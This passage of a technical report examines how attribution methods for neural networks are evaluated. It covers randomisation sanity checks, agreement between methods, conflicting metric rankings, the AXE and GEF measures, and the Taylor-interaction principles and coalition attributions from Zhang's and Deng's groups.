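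Another 2018 study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, which destroys what the network has learned. GB's maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, whereas those of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. The preprint cites this study but doesn't discuss what it implies for GB.

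Researchers have since criticised the randomisation test. According to the University of Potsdam's *Explaining 4.0*, the final report of a German research project on explainable AI, the project developed two improved versions of the test. One averages over slightly altered inputs to reduce noise, and the other measures how much a map's complexity changes when all the weights are randomised. The proof by Nie and colleagues does not rely on the randomisation test, so this criticism does not undermine the case against GB.

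### Agreement between methods

M_mutual compares the maps of two methods, a and b, after scaling each to a length of 1:

$$M_{\text{mutual}}=\mathbb{E}_I\left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\|$$

Identical maps are 0 apart and exactly opposite maps are 2 apart. Unrelated maps are not in the middle, at 1, but at √2, or about 1.414. It is easier to read the results as cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical maps, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For two vectors of length 1 at a distance d,

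$$d^2 = 2-2\cos\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = 1-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

The conversion is exact for a single image. For a distance averaged over many images, it gives an estimate that is never lower than the true average cosine, because the average of d² is at least the square of the average d.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP, GI and LRP verify one another. These are the approximate cosines for the networks on which at least two of the three have maps:

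| Network | GI and LRP | DeepSHAP and LRP | GI and DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| VGG-19 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 (VOC) | – | – | 0.79 |
| ResNet-101 (VOC) | – | – | 0.77 |
| Four CIFAR-10 ResNets | – | – | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Certain pairs of methods agree substantially, but only on certain networks. Where all three methods have maps, at least one pair is always close to unrelated. On the four CIFAR-10 ResNets, every pair of the five methods compared has a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, roughly what two random 1,024-pixel maps would give for a single image. On VGG-16, Grad and GI point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.39. A GI map with mostly negative scores would produce this result, because Grad records only the size of each gradient while GI keeps the sign.

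Agreement is also weak evidence when methods share a design. The version of LRP in the preprint divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, with a small constant ε in the denominator to prevent division by zero. In a network of ReLU units with ε = 0, this rule reduces to gradient times input, so LRP and GI would give identical maps. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1, which makes the maps differ, but the methods are still related. They also describe DeepSHAP's backward rule as similar to LRP's. When such methods agree, they may share an error, a risk that also arises when checking a map against Shapley values.

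The preprint cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as evidence that methods can produce similar maps that are all unreliable. It presents M_mutual only as offering insight into how methods are related, which is a reasonable use for it. The introduction goes further, stating that people usually believe methods with similar maps are more reliable. The results give little support to that belief.

### Conflicting rankings

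The table below gives values, with ranks in brackets, for the five methods that have results on all four measures for VGG-16. The agreement value is each method's average distance from the other five methods compared, calculated for this report from the pairwise results.

| Method | Bias (top 10%) | Unexplained features | Non-robustness | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.00461 (1) | 1.257 (5) | 0.378 (3) | 1.344 (1) |
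| GB | 0.00563 (2) | 1.162 (4) | 0.239 (1) | 1.472 (4) |
| GI | 0.00656 (3) | 1.134 (3) | 0.382 (4) | 1.427 (3) |
| Grad | 0.00764 (4) | 1.114 (2) | 0.362 (2) | 1.474 (5) |
| LIME | 0.00864 (5) | 0.980 (1) | 3.597 (5) | 1.407 (2) |

For these five methods, the rankings by bias and by unexplained features are exact opposites. Zhang and colleagues expected some tension, suggesting that many methods either report accurate scores for the obvious regions or cover the difficult regions more fully. The reversal fits that account, but it also fits the possibility that M_feature gives smooth maps better scores. They call the four measures supplementary to each other and give no rule for combining them, so someone choosing a method for VGG-16 could justify LRP, GB or LIME.

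Such conflicts are common. The University of Potsdam report notes that one metric often ranks a method such as the plain gradient best while another ranks it worst. It also notes that small changes to a metric's settings can make a chosen method look better or worse. *Unifying VXAI* found that the field still has no consensus on which metrics to use.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that better measurement alone will not remove the conflict. They show that three established criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which tests whether the selected words support the prediction by themselves, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the prediction suffers without them. If either of two words in a text is enough for the prediction,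 an explanation that selects only one of them scores very well on sufficiency and very badly on comprehensiveness. Neither score is mistaken, because requiring explanations to be faithful does not settle what claim about the model an explanation expresses, which comparisons test that claim, or how to combine the results.

On this view, the choice must depend on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues apply the idea to the notices in which American lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. The law and the form of the notice determine some of the choices but not others. The measures in the 2019 preprint are meant for any application, so it is hard to say which should count most.

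### Two proposals from 2025

The main contribution of Rawal and colleagues is AXE, a measure that needs neither ground truth nor masking. For each data point, AXE takes the n features with the largest absolute scores and finds the k real data points most similar to it on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the original point from its outputs for these neighbours. A good explanation picks features that make the prediction correct.

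Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever its first feature is positive and ignores the second. If an explanation identifies the first feature as important, the neighbours nearly always share its sign and therefore the same output, so AXE is close to 1. If it identifies the second feature instead, the neighbours' outputs are mixed, and AXE is about 0.5.

The most striking test used models built to hide discrimination, like those in the attack that Kumar and colleagues cite. The models decided by race or sex, but SHAP or LIME would attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten comparisons on credit and criminal justice data, AXE scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. Two measures that perturb the input failed to do so in three and seven comparisons respectively. In one credit model, AXE scored the correct explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while one of the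 perturbation measures scored them 0.032 and 0.148.

AXE uses only real data points, so it needs no baseline value and avoids the masking damage that distorts M_feature. It also doesn't reward a map for staying the same or for resembling other maps. But it measures how well features predict the output, not whether the model uses them. If the second feature in the example were a copy of the first, AXE would rate both explanations equally, even though the model would still ignore the second feature.

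AXE also ignores the scores' sign and size. For the diabetes prediction at the start of this report, it rates SHAP's map 1.0, Integrated Gradients' 0.8, LIME's 0.6 and the plain gradient's 0.4. Reversing the sign of body mass index's score in SHAP's map would leave the map's rating at 1.0, so AXE cannot show whether that feature counted for or against the disease. Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for tabular data, and it would be difficult to apply to photographs because two pictures of the same object can differ at almost every pixel.

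*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). It builds on existing perturbation tests and tests whether distortions in the model's behaviour come with matching distortions in the explanation. Straight-line distances can misrepresent how far a nonlinear model has moved, so GEF measures the changes with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. According to the University of Potsdam report, this corrects for common simplifications, such as treating the effect of a perturbation as constant, and a faster version, Fast-GEF, makes the method practical at scale.

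Hedström and colleagues used GEF on text, images and tables to compare very different kinds of explanation, including local linear approximations and explanations written by language models. This is a wider range than either the 2019 preprint or AXE covers. GEF also has no threshold to set, unlike M_feature, which uses a 5% cut-off.

GEF's clearest advantage is over M_non-robust. If an explanation should change as the model's behaviour changes, a map that stays almost the same is a bad sign, and GB's stability alone would no longer count in its favour. However, GEF still depends on perturbations, and a match between the size of the change in the explanation and the size of the change in the model does not show that the explanation scored the pixels correctly.

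## From scores to mathematical conditions

Zhang (2020) criticized explainable AI (XAI) in *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science*, a tutorial for the AI conference IJCAI. On one slide he put maps from six of the nine attribution methods in the 2019 preprint side by side and wrote that explanation results conflict with each other. He called many explanations heuristic technologies "rather than science". He also complained of thin theoretical foundations and a "lack of convincing enough evaluation metrics".

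He offered Shapley values as a strict alternative, together with interactions, which measure how much the importance of one variable depends on the presence of another. He noted that Shapley values leave open which baseline values are reasonable and how to group the variables of an input into players. His group's later work on learned baselines addresses the first issue, and the rest of its later work on attribution starts from interactions.

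### Independent effects and interactions

The interactions that Ren and colleagues used to choose baseline values are known in game theory as Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set S of variables is:

$$H(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(T)$$

Here F(T) is the output when only the variables in T are visible. The alternating signs remove the effects that smaller sets produce on their own. In the earlier two-pixel example, the pair's dividend is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. Each pixel's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of this dividend.

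In 2023 Huiqi Deng, then a postdoctoral researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used this idea with Zhang and six others to compare attribution methods. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* starts from the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms. Each term multiplies powers of one or more variables' distances from a baseline. The terms with a single variable make up that variable's independent effect, ψ. Deng and her co-authors prove that the terms containing exactly the variables in S add up to the Harsanyi dividend of S. They then prove that fourteen methods, designed for quite different reasons, all compute scores of the form

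$$a_i=\sum_{j}w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_{|S|>1}w_{i,S}\,H(S)$$

The methods differ only in the weights w, which determine how much of each effect a variable receives.

Their example is a network that recognises study rooms and computes 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects share an interaction of 2. The Shapley value divides the interaction equally. Occlusion-1, which masks one variable at a time and records the drop in output, gives the whole interaction to every object:

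| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

### Three principles

Deng and her co-authors propose three principles for a faithful method:

- Low approximation error: the scores should cover nearly all the terms of the expansion. GI, Grad-CAM and LRP-ε (the type of LRP tested in 2019) fail because, according to the paper, they use only first-order terms.
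- No allocation to unrelated variables: an effect should go only to the variables that produce it. Occlusion-patch, which masks whole patches, fails, and so do LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, two relatives of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions separately.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to that effect. Occlusion-1, Occlusion-patch and Prediction Difference (occlusion averaged over several baseline values) fail because they hand out the same interaction repeatedly.

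Six methods pass on all counts: Shapley values, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines) and two versions of DeepLIFT.

To check the theory, Deng and her co-authors compared its predicted scores with those computed by seven of the methods. On second-order polynomials, the errors were zero apart from small inaccuracies in numerical integration. On a small network with sigmoid units, which are smooth, the errors ranged from 0 for GI to 2.69% for Prediction Difference. The test was mild because they used only first- and second-order terms and made the baseline by adding random noise to the input. The expansion therefore had to cover only the difference between an image and a noisy copy of it, rather than between an image and a blank. They did not test the methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, such as LRP and DeepSHAP.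 Taylor expansion also doesn't strictly apply to networks with ReLU units, and the authors treat smooth networks as a guide to how those behave.

They also compared the principles with two existing metrics. The first, infidelity, is the average squared error in using the scores to predict how a perturbation changes the output. Methods that passed all three principles usually had lower infidelity, though low infidelity did not guarantee a pass. This is limited support, because infidelity is one of the three conflicting criteria that Shanklin and colleagues examined. The second metric checks whether the top-scored pixels fall inside a box drawn around the object. Methods that passed did slightly better on it, but the authors caution that human intuition about where the object is need not match the network's logic, and that passing the principles does not make a method ideal.

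### A reversal of the 2019 results

GI and LRP were among the least biased methods in 2019, and LRP nearly always beat DeepSHAP. GI and LRP-ε fail the 2023 principles, while DeepSHAP satisfies them.

The results are compatible, because the bias measure compares numbers on particular networks while the principles apply to a method's formula. A method can satisfy the principles and still give scores far from the Shapley values. Deng and her co-authors prove DeepSHAP's result one layer at a time, treating the units of each layer as the inputs of the next. Suppose one layer computes h = x₁x₂, the next computes y = h·x₃, and all three inputs are 1. DeepSHAP gives h and x₃ half of the output each, then splits h's half between x₁ and x₂, so the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The Shapley values for the whole network are 1/3 each. The layer-by-layer scores go only to variables that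 take part and add up to 1, as the principles require, but they would not get a perfect score on M_pixel.

The proof for LRP-ε relies on the method being identical to GI, but the version with ε = 1 that scored so well on bias is not identical to GI.

The paper is right that GI fails, but the reason it gives is that GI uses only first-order terms. That is correct for an expansion around the input, but the paper defines its interactions by expanding around the baseline. In the study-room example, the gradient for the book is 3 + 2 = 5 when the desk and lamp are present, and the other two gradients are 2. GI therefore gives 5, 2 and 2, the same scores as occlusion. These scores count the interaction three times, which violates complete allocation, a principle that the paper says GI satisfies.

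The choice of expansion point can change how a method is described even when its scores stay the same, as happened with Occlusion-1. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) expanded the network around the input and described Occlusion-1 as using only independent effects. The 2023 paper expanded the network around the baseline and described the same scores as including every interaction in full.

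The principles also cannot test Shapley values independently, because they restate most of the Shapley axioms. A variable that never changes the output takes part in no effect, so a method that allocates nothing to unrelated variables gives it zero, as the dummy axiom requires. If the scores cover the whole expansion and the shares of each effect sum to that effect, the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output, which is the efficiency axiom. If all members of an interaction must also get equal shares, only the Shapley value satisfies the requirements.

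Without that requirement, the principles give no basis for choosing between the methods that pass. For the interaction x₁²x₂x₃², Integrated Gradients divides the effect in the ratio 2:1:2, following the exponents, and the Shapley value divides it equally. Deng and her co-authors think the equal split may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients tends to give larger shares to brighter pixels. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't come from the principles. A method can also pass without being useful for every purpose, as the results of Bilodeau and colleagues for SHAP and Integrated Gradients show.

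The principles are more informative when a method fails them. Occlusion's scores add up to 9 when the output is 5, so anyone who wants the scores to sum to the output has reason to reject the method, whatever they think of Shapley values.

### How to group variables

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) took up the tutorial's other open issue, how to divide an input into players, in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The players in a sentence can be words or smaller tokens, and those in an image can be pixels or regions. No theory determines which to use, and the choice changes the scores. In the study-room example, the Shapley values of the desk and the lamp add up to 1.33. Treating them as a single player from the start leaves only two players to share the interaction of 2, so the pair gets 1 and the book gets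 4.

Zheng and colleagues call a group of variables a coalition and define its attribution as

$$\varphi(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

where I(T) is the interaction of the variables in T. A coalition collects shares only from interactions that contain all its members. Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap between φ(S) and the sum of the members' Shapley values comes entirely from effects that involve some members but not others. For the desk and lamp there is no gap, since both figures are 1.33. For the book and desk, φ is also 1.33, but the Shapley values add up to 4.33. The difference of 3 is the book's independent effect.

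This leads to a measure, Q, of whether a group forms a natural unit. Q is the share of the members' total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. It is 1 for the desk and lamp and 0.31 for the book and desk. The attribution φ similarly measures what the group does as a unit, not how much its members contribute. If the effects of two variables simply add, their φ is 0, however large those effects are.

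Zheng and colleagues trained networks to imitate 20 functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.948 for groups that the true interactions always contained whole, 0.590 for groups that they sometimes split, and 0.013 for groups that they always split. In a language model that classifies film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which includes only half of the title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425.

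The 2019 preprint had objected to using either tests with constructed answers or agreement with human intuition as evidence. Zheng and colleagues repeat its reasoning that the interactions a task requires may differ from those a network has learned, so they trained networks on functions simple enough to leave little doubt about what a well-trained network computes. This is a reasonable compromise, and it weakens the preprint's case against constructed tests.

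A less visible problem comes from using two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction requires all its variables to be present, as Harsanyi dividends do. An OR interaction requires only one of them, such as "boring" or "disappointing" in a negative review. The method splits each masked output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the interactions' total strength.

Unlike Shapley values, coalition attributions depend on this division. In an example that isn't from the paper, suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two words is visible and 0 otherwise. A single OR interaction of 1 describes this output completely, as do AND effects of 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.5 under both descriptions, but the pair's attribution is 1 under the OR description and −1 under the AND description, so its sign depends only on the preference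 for the simpler description.

### Can a few interactions reproduce the output?

That preference would have a firmer basis if trained networks really used few interactions. Zhang's group tests this by trying to rebuild the network's output from the interactions. With dividends, the output for any masked version of an input is the sum over all the sets that remain visible:

$$F(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}H(S),\qquad H(\varnothing)=F(\varnothing)$$

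In the study-room example, two effects reproduce the outputs for all eight masked versions. The output is 5 if everything is visible, 3 if the book is visible but the desk or lamp is missing, and 0 without the book.

However, an exact match is not evidence about the network. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ masked versions and equally many dividends, so the full set reproduces any function, including an untrained network. The test is informative only if a small number of interactions can reproduce the output, and for some functions that is impossible. For example, a function of ten variables that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are visible and 0 otherwise has 1,023 non-zero dividends, the largest with a magnitude of 512.

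At the CVPR conference in 2023, Jie Ren, Zhang and colleagues reported that trained networks typically have a few strong interactions while the rest are close to zero, so the strong ones nearly reproduce the output on masked inputs. Qihan Ren, Zhang and colleagues followed this at ICLR 2024 with a proof that such sparsity arises under three conditions:

- The network has no interactions above a certain order.
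- Its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Its confidence does not fall too steeply as more of the input is masked.

The odd-or-even function violates these conditions. Many classifiers plausibly satisfy them, but the conditions concern behaviour on masked inputs, so a network that reacts strongly to the masking itself could violate them.

This test comes closer to the aim of the 2019 preprint than the three principles do. It needs no ground truth, applies to a particular network and input, and checks the size of the effects as well as their order. But it evaluates a list of interactions, not an attribution map, and it takes a lot of computation. Ten variables already require 1,024 masked versions of the input, which helps explain why Zheng and colleagues picked ten words by hand from each sentence. A photograph has far too many pixels to treat each as a variable,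 so someone must first group them into regions, which brings back the grouping problem.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful scores to predict the effects of interventions, and requires the model to have been trained on, or regularised for, the altered inputs used to define the scores. Most image classifiers don't meet the second requirement, so by this standard their interactions are not a valid basis for attribution, even when a few of them reproduce the classifier's output on every masked input.

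### The group's position in 2025

In the review *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Deng, Pei, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no empirical test of faithfulness is widely accepted as objective, and argue that experiments alone cannot settle disputes about faithfulness. Mathematical principles can expose unfaithful methods, but satisfying every known principle "offers no guarantee of faithfulness". They consider finding a sufficient condition for faithfulness an open problem.

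They advise caution with several methods, including GB, which was the most stable method under masking in 2019. One reason is a 2020 proof by Leon Sixt and colleagues. It applies to methods that, like GB, pass scores back through the network using matrices without negative entries. The product of many such matrices tends towards one that sends every input in nearly the same direction, so the attribution map hardly depends on the class being explained or on what the later layers have learned.

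The review recommends Shapley values, partly because they fit five of its seven mathematical families of attribution methods. This is weak evidence, since several of the families overlap and were built to include Shapley values. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such breadth doesn't guarantee faithfulness, that Shapley values handle causal relationships poorly, and that full faithfulness may be hard to achieve with one score per variable. Some researchers have therefore turned to interactions, and the review cites the CVPR paper from Zhang's group as an example. In an April talk, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Deng (2025) likewise presented interactions as a more accurate and comprehensive account of how networks reach their outputs.

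Replacing metrics with principles has not removed the disagreements, because the verdict still depends on which conditions one chooses. One version of DeepLIFT satisfies all three of the 2023 principles, yet the review lists it among the methods that violate faithfulness principles, because it fails an older set of axioms from the researchers who introduced SHAP.

### Did this work grow out of the 2019 preprint?

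The main evidence for a connection is that Zhang took part in all of this work and repeated the same complaints. In the tutorial he objected that explanation methods lack "mutuality", which recalls the name of the preprint's agreement measure, M_mutual. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2024) added to the abstract of the journal version, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, that there is no universally accepted criterion for preferring one method over another.

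However, Zhang left the preprint out of the reference list that opens his tutorial, and the 2023 paper doesn't cite it. To test their principles empirically, Deng and her co-authors used infidelity and bounding boxes rather than any of the four measures from 2019. The 2025 review cites the 2019 survey by Yang, Du and Hu on the lack of ground truth instead of Zhang's preprint.

That choice is revealing because Mengnan Du and Xia Hu, two of the survey's three authors, also worked on Deng's Taylor framework in 2020. Deng developed it without Zhang, at Sun Yat-sen University and during a visit to Texas A&M University. It covered seven methods and already had three principles: low approximation error, correct contribution assignment and unbiased baseline selection. After she moved to Shanghai, the framework was expanded to fourteen methods and Harsanyi dividends were added. The condition on baselines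 was dropped, and correct assignment was split into two principles. The dividends are the part most likely to have come from Zhang's laboratory, which was already studying interactions by the time of the tutorial.

Judging attribution methods by mathematical conditions is older than either project. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed two axioms, one of which requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. They found that most known methods failed to satisfy both axioms, and designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy them. The 2019 preprint probably shares a motive with the later work, but the later work's methods came mainly from Deng's earlier framework, the study of interactions and this axiomatic tradition.
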